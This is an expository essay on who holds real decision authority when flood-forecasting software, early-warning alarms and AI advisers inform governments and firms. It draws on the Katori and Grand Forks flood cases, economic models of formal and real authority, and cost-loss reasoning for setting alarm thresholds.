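# Human decision authority when automated systems warn and advise governments and firms

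## What it means to decide when a machine informs the decision

Decision authority is the right to determine what an institution will do, including the right to refuse, change or stop an action. Governments and firms have always exercised it with advice from people such as surveyors, accountants and intelligence officers. Much of that advice now comes from software that forecasts floods using river models, raises missile alarms using radar and satellite data, and sorts applicants for loans or benefits by statistical score. The institutions that use these systems usually maintain that a person still decides. Engineers, lawyers and disaster researchers have examined that claim, but they often mean different things by "decide".

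An advisory system automatically produces a forecast, score, ranking or recommendation for someone else to act on. An early-warning system, in the narrow sense, monitors a danger and raises an alarm when its estimate of that danger passes a set level. The entry *Early warning system* from UNDRR, the United Nations disaster-risk office, uses the term more broadly to include communication and preparedness as well. The two kinds of system are often combined, as in the flood software that some Japanese municipalities have tried.

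### From the river to the evacuation order

In August 2021, Katori, a city on the Tone River east of Tokyo, was testing a program called IDR4M. Kyushu University and FRICS, a river-information foundation, had been building it with municipalities since 2018. Tsukahara (2023) describes the project in *The Transdisciplinary Approach to Developing an Integrated Water-Related Disaster Information System*. The program divides the land into 250-metre squares and updates the risk forecast for each square every ten minutes, looking up to twelve hours ahead.

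Yasuhiro Mitani's slides on the program's development, *市町村災害対応統合システムの開発* (三谷, 2023), give a timeline for a typhoon that came on 8 August. At 9:10 the forecast for 13:10 showed parts of the city at the level where elderly people, and others who need more time, should leave. The national weather agency issued a heavy-rain warning at 13:36. At 13:40 the forecast for 16:40 showed the affected area growing. At 14:50 the city called for elderly people to evacuate, and it lifted the call at 18:25.

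The process behind that afternoon went from measurement to estimate, threshold, alarm, recommendation, decision, action and later review. Some person or body had made a choice at every step.

Even measurement, which looks like the most neutral of them, depends on what the municipality supplies. Before the program can run there, the municipality has to register fifteen kinds of local data, including hazard maps, shelter locations and the distribution of buildings. Outside the research phase it also pays for this work, which FRICS (河川情報センター) estimates in *IDR4M* (2020) at roughly two to three million yen. Every later stage lacks whatever data the city leaves out or fails to keep current.

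The developers' choices influence the estimate most. A full physical simulation of a flood takes too long to run in real time, so the team trained an AI model on the results of such simulations. Mitani reports 98 per cent accuracy for one version, which appears to mean agreement with the simulation rather than with real floods. The team then combined the hazard with the vulnerability of the people in its path, which they measured largely by how long residents would need to reach a shelter. Under that formula, a district of old people far from a shelter reaches a given risk level in shallower water than a district of young families near one. This may well be good policy, but it is a policy choice, and an official looking at the map sees only a colour.

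A threshold is the level at which an estimate becomes an alarm or a recommendation to act. Japanese municipalities set their own criteria for evacuation orders, and the Cabinet Office (内閣府), in *避難情報等について*, describes its national guideline as reference material for that work. Where to set a threshold depends on how one weighs a missed flood against a needless evacuation. When the Mogami River flooded parts of Higashine in July 2020, the city had held back its evacuation order because the river had not reached the city's standard. Neighbouring municipalities had already issued theirs, and residents asked why Higashine had not, according to Ikarashi (2023) in *Aiming for Zero Evacuation Delays via Flood Predictions and Evacuation Orders*, an article from Hitachi, which sells flood-prediction software. A threshold becomes a trigger when crossing it sets off an action the city specified in advance,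 such as sounding the sirens.

IDR4M's designers chose who receives its alarms. The system runs in a web browser, and river offices and prefectural agencies with a password can see the same screen as the city. In Katori, the 9:10 forecast reached the official on duty, who does not have the power to order an evacuation.

The program uses three colours to turn risk levels into recommendations. Red corresponds to an evacuation order, orange to preparation and the early departure of the elderly, and yellow-green to opening the shelters. Parliament helps define these terms. Until May 2021, Japanese law had both an evacuation "advisory" and a stronger "instruction". DINF's *Bill for the Partial Revision of the Basic Act on Disaster Management* explains that parliament merged them because many people had stayed put when they heard the weaker word and few understood the difference.

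The decision to evacuate belongs to the mayor. Hosonuma-Kishimoto (2023), in *The Transdisciplinary Approach Developing an Integrated Water-Related Disaster Information System for Municipalities*, draws "Mayor Decision" as a separate box between the AI analysis and the evacuation. In Katori, the evacuation call came more than five hours after the first forecast and 74 minutes after the official rain warning. These times cannot show how much the forecast influenced the mayor's decision, because the city may have used the morning to prepare or may simply have waited for the weather agency. Mitani claims only that the forecast gave staff time to get ready.

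Staff then open shelters, and families leave or stay. Review comes last and shapes later recommendations. In workshops, officials from Katori and four other municipalities worked through past disasters and decided when they would have issued orders, while the program logged what they looked at. The developers used the results to tune its recommendations. In Kakogawa, they changed how the vulnerability formula treats elderly people. So the recommendation a mayor receives may already reflect the judgement of the mayor's own staff.

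### A number that people read in different ways

People stop seeing some of these choices once the software is running. In April 1997 the Red River of the North flooded Grand Forks, North Dakota, and East Grand Forks, Minnesota, and drove 50,000 people from their homes, according to MPR News' *Flood forecasting improves after 1997 disaster* (2007). The flood caused about $3.6 billion in damage in and around the two towns, according to the National Weather Service's *Executive Summary* of its review.

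The agency's model predicted volumes of water, and a rating curve converted these into the river heights that the towns needed. On 14 April forecasters expected a peak flow of 110,000 cubic feet per second, above the top of the curve that government surveyors had drawn from past measurements. The software therefore extended the curve by logarithmic extrapolation, which the forecasters had selected from three available methods. The National Weather Service's *Forecasting Methodology*, another chapter of the review, notes that the display gave a visual cue of the extension but no explicit warning. The forecast that day was a crest of 50 feet, but the river reached 54.35. The reviewers compared the height that the original curve would have given with the actual height and found a gap of about 3.8 feet. They attributed 2.0 feet to the river's very gentle slope, which causes the same flow to occur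 at different heights as the water rises and falls, and 0.8 to the bridges, but could not explain 0.6.

For weeks before that, the agency had published an outlook with two figures, 47.5 feet if no more rain or snow fell and 49 feet with normal precipitation. The higher figure was roughly a median. At East Grand Forks, the river had reached or passed it in six of twelve outlooks since 1980. The National Weather Service's *Service Delivery* records that many local users nevertheless took the two figures as a minimum and a maximum. The 49-foot figure was only 0.2 feet above a flood that the city had survived in 1979. Once the crest forecasts began to climb by half a foot or a foot at a time, crews kept adding "just one more foot" to the levees, without any order from the Weather Service, until it was too late to shift resources to critical buildings or higher neighbourhoods.

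The survey after the flood is an example of a review that led to changes. The agency later installed 20 more gauges and added the submerged bridges to its model, as MPR News' *Lessons from the flood* (2007) reports.

### Authority, influence, expertise and responsibility

The title question of Pielke's study of the flood, *Who decides?* (1999), combines several things that were separate in Grand Forks.

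Causal influence is making a difference to what happens. The extended rating curve affected how high crews built the levees, but neither the curve nor the forecasters who chose it had the right to decide that height. Expertise is knowing more about the subject. The forecasters understood the river's behaviour better than most town officials did, but that knowledge gave them no power to clear a street. Responsibility is being answerable for what happened. Some residents criticised the Weather Service for an inaccurate warning, although the decisions about the flood fight had been local. Authority is different from all three because it is the right to make the decision. In Katori, the mayor could have looked at an orange district and declined to call for its evacuation.

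Pielke wanted to keep decision authority separate from expertise. According to *El Niño Policy Issues*, in the online textbook Oceanography in the 21st Century, he concluded that flood-fight decisions belong at the local level and that the Weather Service should not determine how much risk a community faces. Hydrologists can estimate the chance of a 54-foot crest, but that estimate doesn't settle how much a town should spend to protect against it. However, a forecaster who publishes a single figure with no range around it has already partly set the town's risk. Pielke's other recommendations address this problem. He asked the agency to understand and communicate its uncertainty better, and towns to depend less on forecasts.

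### Four functions and degrees of automation

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, separate four functions that a designer can automate independently and to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. They rate the selection of an action on a ten-step scale. At the bottom, the computer gives no help. Further up, it lists the options, then narrows them to a few, then suggests one, then carries out its suggestion if a person approves. At the sixth step, the person has a limited time to veto before the computer acts. Above that, the computer acts first and the person may or may not be told. At the top, it acts without regard to the person.

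The two flood cases look quite different when set out this way.

| Function | Katori, 2021 | Grand Forks, 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Software collects rainfall, river levels and official warnings | Gauges, with survey crews measuring the flow during the flood |
| Analysing it | Software calculates risk every ten minutes | Software runs the river model; hydrologists review and adjust the results |
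| Selecting an action | Software suggests a level for each district; the mayor chooses | Local officials choose, with a predicted river height to go on |
| Carrying it out | City staff and residents | City staff, levee crews and residents |

This is why "who decides?" has no single answer. Katori's mayor could accept or reject any suggestion, and so had full say over selecting an action, but had very little say over the analysis on the day. If the formula had understated the danger in some district, the map would have shown no suggestion there to accept or reject, and the mayor's power to refuse suggestions would not have helped the people living there. A city could instead have people do all the analysis and a computer send the phone alerts as soon as the mayor signs. That would also be heavy automation, but it would have much less effect on what the city does.

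Parasuraman and his colleagues add that automation changes human work as well as replacing it. One mayor who trained on IDR4M said that the city used to issue orders for its whole flood zone based on the water level, whereas the program showed which places would become dangerous first. The developers chose which comments to publish, so this is weak evidence that the program improves decisions. But the comment does show that the mayor's decision changed from whether to evacuate the flood zone to which district to evacuate first.

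### In, on and out of the loop

Public debate mostly uses a coarser vocabulary, much of it from weapons policy. A human is in the loop when the system cannot act until a person approves the action. A human is on the loop when the system acts unless a person intervenes. A human is out of the loop when the system acts and nobody can approve or stop it. *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, from the Arms Control Association, traces "in the loop", as applied to weapons, to a 2012 United States Defense Department definition.

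The first two differ in what happens when the person does nothing. Katori's mayor was in the loop, so if the mayor had been asleep or unreachable and nobody else had stepped in, no call to evacuate would have gone out. If the mayor had instead been on the loop, with alerts going to every phone after ten minutes unless someone canceled them, the mayor's inaction would have led to an evacuation.

The terms describe approval of an action and do not specify how far the first two functions are automated. Nuclear policy commitments differ on whether they cover those functions. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, which includes gathering and analyzing information. The statement that Presidents Biden and Xi made in 2024 covers only the decision to use the weapons. The Arms Control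 Association finds that the nuclear powers have no agreed definition or guideline for how AI tools may be used in these operations.

Putting a person in the loop does not guarantee that person authority over the decision. *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance*, a FedScoop opinion article about American federal agencies, argues that a reviewer can satisfy the requirement for human review on paper while lacking the time, information or institutional backing to challenge the system. The article offers no measurements, but researchers can test whether this happens.

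### Two questions about control

One question is how institutions that use such systems allocate authority in practice, and who or what ends up settling the outcome. Whoever has the right to decide (formal authority) may not have effective control over the decision (real authority), so a statute or an organisation chart gives only part of the answer. The other question is one of principle. If two cities use the same software and issue the same orders in every storm, what would have to be true for one of them to be directing its system while the other is directed by it?

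As a working definition, institutional steering means that an institution sets, understands and can revise the goals and limits of its systems, and that its actions change when its reasons change. Machine direction means that an institution's actions follow a system's outputs regardless of the institution's own reasons, and that the institution cannot in practice change this.

Neither definition depends on how often people and software agree. A city that follows its flood map in every storm may still be in control, provided it would act differently if it had reason to. A city can also meet one definition without meeting the other. For example, a town might choose its own thresholds and be able to switch the program off, even though nobody at the town hall could explain why one district turns orange before another.

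## The right to decide and actual control of the decision

A town that can switch off its flood program has kept the right to decide about evacuations. Whether it also controls those decisions depends on how much its officials know at the time beyond what the program shows them. Companies have the same problem, because the person entitled to decide often knows less than the person giving advice. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) uses a mathematical model to explain how someone with formal authority can lack real authority. For example, shareholders have formal authority over the board, but top executives may dominate it, and those executives often approve whatever their divisions propose.

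### How an adviser comes to control the outcome

Their model has two people, a principal who holds the right to decide and an adviser who investigates possible projects for her. There are at least three projects, and they all look alike beforehand. Some are bad enough that anyone who has learned nothing prefers to do nothing, which is worth zero to both. The project that suits the principal best earns her a profit B. The one that suits the adviser best gives him a private benefit b, perhaps an easier job or a better career, and earns her αB on average. The number α, which is above 0 and at most 1, measures how far his favourite also serves her purposes. Likewise, her favourite is worth βb to him.

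Both then investigate. The principal learns what every project is worth with probability E, and the adviser with probability e. Each can raise their own probability by working harder, but each further increase takes more effort.

If the principal has learned the values, she picks her own favourite. If only the adviser has learned them, he proposes his favourite and she accepts, since αB is better than nothing and she has no better candidate. If neither has learned anything, they do nothing. The adviser therefore determines the outcome with probability (1 − E)e. The principal's expected payoff, before the cost of her effort, is EB + (1 − E)eαB.

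Suppose the adviser is a program that nearly always has an answer (e = 0.95), and an official learns enough to judge for herself in one case out of five. Her caseload then grows, and the share of cases in which she can do so falls to one in twenty.

| What happens | E = 0.2 | E = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| The official picks her own favourite | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| The program's proposal goes through | 0.76 | 0.90 |
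| Nothing happens | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The rules are the same in both columns. The official still signs every decision, and accepting the proposal is the best she can do with what she knows. Real reviewers may also approve proposals out of habit or fatigue, but the model's result doesn't depend on this.

These figures measure control, and the two parties disagree much less often. In a simple version of the model, only two projects are worth doing, and α is the chance that both parties prefer the same one. If α is 0.9, the official ends up with a project she would not have picked in about 8 per cent of cases before her caseload grew and 9 per cent afterwards. Because this change is so small, an auditor who looked only for bad outcomes would hardly notice that control had moved.

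A better adviser also gives the principal less reason to look for herself. Her gain from raising E is (1 − αe)B per unit of probability. With α still at 0.9, that gain is 0.55B if the adviser knows the answer half the time and about 0.15B if the adviser knows it 95 per cent of the time. An office that buys a more accurate program can therefore lose control of its decisions even if its workload doesn't rise, because its staff sensibly spend their time on something else.

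Aghion and Tirole see an advantage in limited oversight when the adviser is a person. He has more to gain from studying the options when his boss is less likely to overrule him, so he works harder. They conclude that a firm does best when its managers have more subordinates than they can comfortably supervise. Software does not search more thoroughly when its user stops checking, so an office that overloads its software reviewers gives up control without gaining any extra initiative.

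The right to decide can still be useful to a principal who knows nothing about the projects. Suppose one project would do her real harm, and the adviser can prove what each project is worth. She can refuse to approve any of them until he has ruled out the harmful one. But she can refuse safely in this model only because doing nothing causes no loss. A mayor who holds out for better evidence while the river rises may be making the worst choice available, and so has much less bargaining power.

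In another version of the model, the adviser can start without approval and the principal can stop him afterwards, at some loss to herself. She steps in only when the benefit to her exceeds that loss. This is roughly the position of a human on the loop, who may knowingly let a poor action run because reversing it would be worse.

All this makes real authority hard to measure. Counting how often the principal overrules the adviser can understate the principal's control, because an adviser who expects a refusal may never make the proposal. With software, overrides can also be rare because the advice already reflects the judgement of the people it advises. A mayor who never overrides IDR4M, the flood program that Katori tested, might be deferring to the program, or might be receiving advice based on the judgement that the city's own officials gave its developers in workshops.

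### Who should have the final say

A firm can also hand over the right to decide. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts the model to a firm that can give the final say to either an employee or an AI. The AI investigates in the principal's place, so E is now the probability that the AI finds the best project for the firm. By making an effort, the employee learns about the projects with probability e. The employee's preferred project is worth αB to the firm. One example is a long-haul driver who would like to go through a friend's town for lunch but may handle unusual roadworks better than the software.

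When the AI finds an answer, its choice serves the firm at least as well as the employee's would. But an employee without the final say has less reason to learn, and may, as Athey and colleagues put it, "fall asleep at the wheel". If the AI has the final say, the employee's knowledge matters only when the AI has found nothing, so learning is worth (1 − E)b to them. If the employee has the final say, their knowledge always counts, and without it they fall back on the AI's choice, which is worth βb to them. Learning is then worth (1 − Eβ)b, which is more whenever the AI and the employee disagree about what is best.

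Suppose an AI finds the best project, worth B to the firm, 60 per cent of the time (E = 0.6), and an employee's favourite project is worth 90 per cent as much (α = 0.9). Let p be the employee's chance of finding that favourite. The firm can expect 0.6B + 0.36pB if the AI decides and 0.6B + 0.30pB if the employee decides. Since p may depend on who decides, the firm should let the employee decide only if having the final say makes them more than 1.2 times as likely to find their favourite. Once E reaches α, the firm should give the AI the final say however hard the employee would work.

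The same loss of effort can make a worse AI more profitable than a better one. Suppose the AI has authority and finds the best project with probability E. In one worked case, with a simple cost of effort, the employee then finds out with probability 1 − E, and the firm's payoff is B multiplied by E + α(1 − E)². With α at 0.9, the payoff is 0.90B without an AI and 0.74B with an AI that finds the best project 60 per cent of the time. Every improvement in the AI lowers the payoff until its reliability reaches about 44 per cent, and the firm earns more with the AI than without it only above about 89 per cent. The example assumes that an employee working alone always finds out, but the payoff could fall in the same way with a less perfect employee.

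Bias can help the firm too, but only when the employee has the final say. If the AI sometimes recommends a project that is bad for both the employee and the firm, the employee is less comfortable falling back on its advice and has more reason to investigate. The paper calls this "antagonistic AI".

The paper has no data on whether firms do any of this, and a flood office seems unlikely to make its own forecasts less precise to keep mayors alert. The more useful result is that people whose knowledge rarely affects the outcome have less reason to acquire it, and are then less able to help when the AI has no answer. The model also assumes that everyone knows how reliable the AI is and that the AI pursues the firm's goals, although the paper acknowledges that specifying those goals for a machine is difficult.

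### Control over the menu

Both models take the list of projects as given. In practice, whoever draws up the list can steer a decision without approving anything. The IDR4M map gives a mayor three suggested responses, one for each colour, and the mayor has to think of any others unaided. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) uses the title phrase for automated systems through which some people exercise power over others by largely determining what those others can find out, what they can get and which options they have.

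Several papers from 2026 develop this idea by argument, without experiments. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) applies it to research teams. A participant who controls which hypotheses and evidence reach the lead scientist can influence which experiment is chosen, even without the right to approve it.

A system's categories can also shape a decision at an earlier stage. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, points out that a system may turn need into a predicted cost, or merit into a score, before anybody considers a particular person. A welfare official who works down a list sorted by predicted cost has accepted that definition of need, perhaps without noticing. Ji argues that having many options does not prevent this, because all of them may rest on the same definition.

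Framing is the third route, and it can operate without anyone intending it. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) describes an analyst who finds, with moderate confidence, that option A is best if demand holds up and a certain supplier stays available. An AI summarises the analysis, a manager turns the summary into a briefing, and the executive may read only that "analysis identifies Option A as optimal". Each step is reasonable, but the executive ends up approving a claim that nobody in the chain had grounds to make.

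There is less experimental evidence, and it does not show that control over the options is always harmful. In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (2025), participants weighing a personal decision met AI-generated versions of their future selves. Among those who also met a future self living out a third option generated by the system, 20 per cent chose that option, compared with 2.7 per cent of the control group. Adding an option clearly changed what people chose. But participants were considering their own lives, and the third option may simply have been a good one.

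Removing options can improve people's decisions. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people play a game about containing a wildfire. At each turn, an AI scored every burning tile available to the player, and the software blocked those that scored too far below the best one. The researchers could set the cut-off anywhere from leaving every tile open to leaving only the highest-scoring one. Players with this support did about 30 per cent better than people playing alone and over 2 per cent better than the AI playing alone.

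So the players had less freedom and got better results, probably because the AI prevented their worst mistakes while they could still correct some of the AI's. But the game had an agreed score, and Straitouri and colleagues set the cut-off to maximise it. A welfare office has no such score, so whoever decides how far to narrow a caseworker's options is also likely to be deciding what counts as a good result.

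### Whose control is it?

One could object that a program cannot control a decision because, unlike the adviser in the 1997 model, it has no private benefit to pursue. On this view, only someone who can have a purpose and answer for it can hold authority, so an official who follows a program's advice has only used a tool.

Hill argues that contributing to a judgement does not entitle a system to authorise anything, because producing an explanation on request is different from holding a post in which others can call it to account. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) similarly distinguishes the authority that an organisation's rules can give to a machine's outputs from the authority a person holds in a role, which the machine does not have.

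But an official can lose control of a decision to a program even if the program has no interests. In the model, the adviser's private benefit motivates him to work, but it also draws his proposals away from what the principal would want. A program needs no motive to run, and its developers' choices about what to optimise can also draw its proposals away from what the official would want. If she knows too little to reject a proposal, she has lost control of the outcome.

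The usual reply to the objection is that real authority has passed to the people behind the program, such as the developer, the vendor or the department that configured it. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar, 2022) notes that digital systems often remove the options their designer disfavours. The designer's preference has then shaped the decision through the program.

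*Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) applies the reply to firms that take advice from commercial language models. Park argues that a model can gain real authority when it proposes the options and frames the trade-offs, even though managers still sign off on the decision. The vendor's training limits which recommendations the model will produce, and customers cannot remove those limits by rewording their instructions.

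Park tested how firm the limits are with twenty business dilemmas, each offering a cautious option and a more commercial one. In one, contamination at a food plant is below the legal limit but rising, and the firm can either keep producing and monitor it or stop and find the source. Each model answered fifty times with neutral wording and fifty times under each of three kinds of pressure, such as looming bankruptcy. Park counted a reversal when a model mostly chose the cautious option with neutral wording but mostly chose the commercial one under pressure.

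Meta's Llama 3.1 reversed in 67 per cent of cases before it was trained to follow instructions and a set of values, and in 9 per cent afterwards. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini reversed in 25 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 in under 2 per cent.

The change in Llama is less dramatic than it looks because the earlier version had chosen the cautious option only 58 per cent of the time in the dilemmas that counted, so a small influence could change its choice. A customer may also want a model that will not keep a contaminated line running for money. Park deliberately used short prompts, so it remains unclear how far a firm's detailed instructions could change the answers. No managers took part, so the experiment provides evidence only about what the models recommend, not what firms then do.

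In dilemmas about harm to third parties, GPT-5 mini reversed in seven of nine cases and Claude Haiku in one of nine. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a firm choosing between two suppliers is also choosing which of its trade-offs it can reopen later.

In a second test, the two versions of Llama ranked five groups in decisions such as where to cut costs. The earlier version put shareholders first 69 per cent of the time and customers first 8 per cent of the time. After the further training, shareholders came first 28 per cent of the time and customers 42 per cent.

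The reply about designers fits this shift fairly well. Meta chose the training and could have chosen differently, and customers who use the finished model are left with its priorities. Park's results cannot show, however, whether anyone at Meta meant customers to overtake shareholders in those priorities. The reply fits IDR4M better, because the developers knowingly decided how much weight to give the time residents need to reach a shelter, and a mayor looking at the map during a storm could not change that weight.

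It does not fit the earlier version of Llama well. Park attributes that version's preference for shareholders to its training text, and nobody seems to have chosen that preference. Meta may be responsible for leaving it in place, but that does not mean Meta decided what the preference would be.

The reply is also incomplete for any vendor that sells one general model to thousands of customers. The adviser in Aghion and Tirole's model gains control by knowing what the principal's possible projects are worth, but the vendor probably does not know that the food plant exists. The vendor instead controls a tendency across many firms' decisions. This may matter more to society than control over any single decision, but the vendor could not easily use it to get a particular result at a particular plant.

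The reply also doesn't help when caveats disappear between an analyst and an executive. The analyst, the manager and the maker of the summarising software each influence the result, but none of them chooses it. Hill notes that this can happen without AI, and it did in Grand Forks, where nobody had decided that the 49-foot forecast should be treated as a maximum.

In cases like these an official has formal authority but nobody has real authority, which changes what an institution can do. A firm whose vendor has control can bargain for a say in the settings or buy from someone else. Park recommends testing models on the firm's own kinds of dilemma before buying and after every update. But a firm that has lost its analyst's caveats has nobody to bargain with, so the executive has to see the conditions attached to option A before signing. The executive also needs enough time and standing to send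 the briefing back if those conditions are missing.

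## The threshold that turns a forecast into a warning

Alarms are designed to leave out the forecast's caveats. If the threshold is below 20 per cent, the official on duty gets the same alarm whether a flood model puts the chance of a flood at 20 per cent or 80 per cent. How she should respond depends on how often such alarms are followed by floods and how much harm a mistake would do to her town.

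### Four outcomes and a base rate

An alarm is a hit if a flood follows and a false alarm if none does. A flood without an alarm is a miss, and silence when no flood comes is a correct silence. The US National Weather Service sorts its tornado warnings the same way, as Trainor, Nagele and colleagues explain in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015).

Suppose a town floods on 1 per cent of days. Its warning system detects 90 per cent of the floods and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of the days without a flood. Over 10,000 days, the system catches 90 of the 100 floods and misses 10. It also raises 495 false alarms on the other 9,900 days. So only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15 per cent, come before a flood.

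When floods are rare, a system that detects 90 per cent of them is right in far fewer than 90 per cent of its alarms. The share of correct alarms depends on the base rate, meaning how common floods are. Here dry days outnumber floods by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate on dry days can produce far more false alarms than correct ones. In a town that floods on 10 per cent of days, about 67 per cent of the same system's alarms would be correct.

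Two honest descriptions of the same system can therefore sound very different. A vendor can say that it gives a false alarm on 5 per cent of dry days, and a critic can say that 85 per cent of its alarms are false. The Weather Service uses the critic's measure, which it calls the false alarm ratio. For tornado warnings, the ratio was 74 per cent over the five years before Trainor and colleagues wrote.

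Lowering the threshold for a flood warning lets the system catch more floods, because it raises an alarm on weaker signs. But weak signs also appear when no flood follows, so false alarms rise too. Only a better forecast, from new gauges or a better model, can reduce both missed floods and false alarms.

### What a mistake costs

Let C be the cost of acting, including buses, shelters and lost business, and let L be the loss that acting avoids. L is smaller than the total flood damage because an evacuation saves people and some belongings, but not houses. If the town acts, it pays C whether or not the river floods. If it does nothing, it loses L with probability p, so its expected loss is pL. Acting is cheaper on average when C is less than pL, or equivalently, when p is greater than C/L. Forecasters call this the cost-loss rule.

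If an evacuation costs 2 million and avoids a loss of 40 million, the threshold for evacuating is a 5 per cent chance of a flood. A town facing those figures should evacuate when an alarm means a 15 per cent chance. A second town with more hotels and factories to close might pay 10 million for an evacuation that avoids the same loss. Its threshold is 25 per cent, so it should not evacuate in response to the same alarm.

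A town can also use the same two amounts to choose the threshold. The table adds a higher and a lower threshold to the one above, with invented but plausible error rates, and assumes that the town evacuates at every alarm. Costs are in millions over the 10,000 days.

| Threshold | Floods caught | Floods missed | False alarms | Chance that an alarm means a flood | Total cost if C = 2 | Total cost if C = 10 |
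|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 40 | 99 | 38% | 1,918 | 3,190 |
| Middle | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% | 1,570 | 6,250 |
| Low | 98 | 2 | 990 | 9% | 2,256 | 10,960 |

The town with cheap evacuations does best with the middle setting. At the low setting, an alarm still means a 9 per cent chance of a flood, which is above the town's 5 per cent bar for evacuating, so it would be right to evacuate each time. But the town would be worse off than at the middle setting, because the 503 extra alarms warn of only eight more floods.

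The town with expensive evacuations should choose the high setting. If a vendor installed the system at the middle setting and the town evacuated at every alarm, it would lose more than the 4,000 million it would lose with no warnings at all. The town could ignore the alarms, but it would then also ignore those raised when the forecast probability was close to 100%.

Whoever sets the threshold makes part of the decision, and a mayor who sees only an alarm cannot easily reverse that part. In 2020, the Japanese city of Higashine waited for the river to reach the city's own standard, so it had made much of that day's decision when it adopted the standard. A town that ties its sirens to the threshold makes nearly all of the decision in advance.

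The rule is less neutral than it looks. Someone has to put a figure on lives to calculate L. Shopkeepers may bear most of C while people near the river bear most of L, a conflict that the single ratio does not show. The rule only minimises average cost, so a town that could not recover from one very large loss may reasonably act at a lower probability than C/L.

### Leaving the values to the institution

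One remedy is to send the town the probability, either with the alarm or instead of it. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) cites earlier work by Roulston and Smith on this point. Whoever issues a yes-or-no forecast assumes how many false alarms its users will tolerate, whereas a probability lets users apply their own tolerance.

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb have a general theory of this division of labour, which distinguishes prediction, or filling in missing information, from judgement, or working out how much each possible outcome is worth. Machines are making prediction cheaper, and the economists argue that this makes judgement more valuable. In the flood example, the model supplies p and the town supplies C and L. The town gains more from having thought about C and L when the model's estimate of p is better.

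The arrangement is close to what Pielke wanted after the Grand Forks flood. It also lets one forecast serve both towns above without requiring the forecaster to know about hotels.

However, the town then has to work out C and L before the storm, which a small town may never have done. Officials who receive a probability but don't know their own threshold will probably ask the vendor what other towns use, and the vendor will then be setting the threshold again.

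### Values inside the forecast

A deeper objection is that nobody can produce p without making value choices. Rudner (1953) gave the classic argument in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers now call this the argument from inductive risk.

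Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher of probability, replied in 1956 that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is without accepting or rejecting it, and leave the decision to people who have something at stake. In the case of the two towns, a forecaster who announced that a flood was coming would have to apply some threshold, and no single threshold suits both towns.

Rudner anticipated this kind of reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 15 per cent accepts the hypothesis that 15 per cent is the right figure, and must again decide whether the evidence for it is good enough. This argument doesn't seem decisive, because a forecaster can be 15 per cent confident of a flood without first accepting a separate claim about her own confidence, just as a gambler can take odds of six to one without having a theory about those odds.

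Heather Douglas's 2000 version of the argument is harder to avoid because it concerns work scientists do before they calculate any probability. They choose methods and classify ambiguous evidence, and errors at those stages also have consequences. In toxicology, her main case, somebody has to decide whether a borderline tissue sample shows a tumour before anyone can calculate a cancer rate. The forecasters at Grand Forks made this kind of choice when they picked one of three ways to extend the rating curve.

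Jeffrey's defenders can answer that the forecasters should have run all three methods and reported the spread, which would have been an improvement. But a flood model involves many such choices, such as which years of data to use and how to treat a faulty sensor, and no team can attach a probability to every one. At some point the developers have to decide that a method is good enough, and they can reasonably consider floods and needless evacuations when they do.

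An institution can partly check a model's forecasts against past floods. If floods follow on about 15 per cent of the days when the model gave a 15 per cent chance, the developers have not inflated the figure out of caution. However, in a town that floods on 1 per cent of days, a model that gave a 1 per cent chance every day would pass this test but be useless. Two models that pass can also differ in which districts they forecast well, which depends on where someone paid for gauges. Severe floods are so rare that a town may have only a few cases to check.

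Jeffrey therefore seems right that forecasters can leave the threshold to the town, but wrong if he meant that nothing else in a forecast involves values. A town that receives probabilities instead of an alarm can set its own threshold. It still depends on the developers for many other choices, and has to ask to find out what they were.

### Do people stop listening?

The cost-loss rule ignores how one alarm affects the response to the next. If a false alarm makes people slower to respond next time, it has a further cost, D. The town should then act only when pL is greater than C + (1 − p)D, which means when p is greater than (C + D)/(L + D). If D is 1 million, the threshold for the town with cheap evacuations rises from 5 per cent to about 7.3 per cent. *Optimal Evacuation-Decisions* (Wiens, Mahdavian and colleagues, 2020) also models evacuation as a trade-off between the precision of warnings,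 the cost of leaving and trust.

The measured evidence on whether D is large is mixed, but many forecasters assume that it is, as in the fable of the boy who cried wolf. One resident of Carnation, a town in Washington state where a siren has repeatedly sounded by mistake, told the science magazine Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real.

Experiments mostly find that false alarms reduce compliance, though not by much. In a study by LeClerc and Joslyn, which Insurance Journal described in *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015), participants decided whether to salt roads against overnight ice. People whose software gave 38 false alarms in 56 recommendations trusted it less, and followed it less often, than people whose software gave 29 in 45. But Lim and colleagues point out that lowering the false alarm ratio in the same study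 did not significantly improve compliance. Cutting false alarms meant missing more icy nights, which may also have damaged trust.

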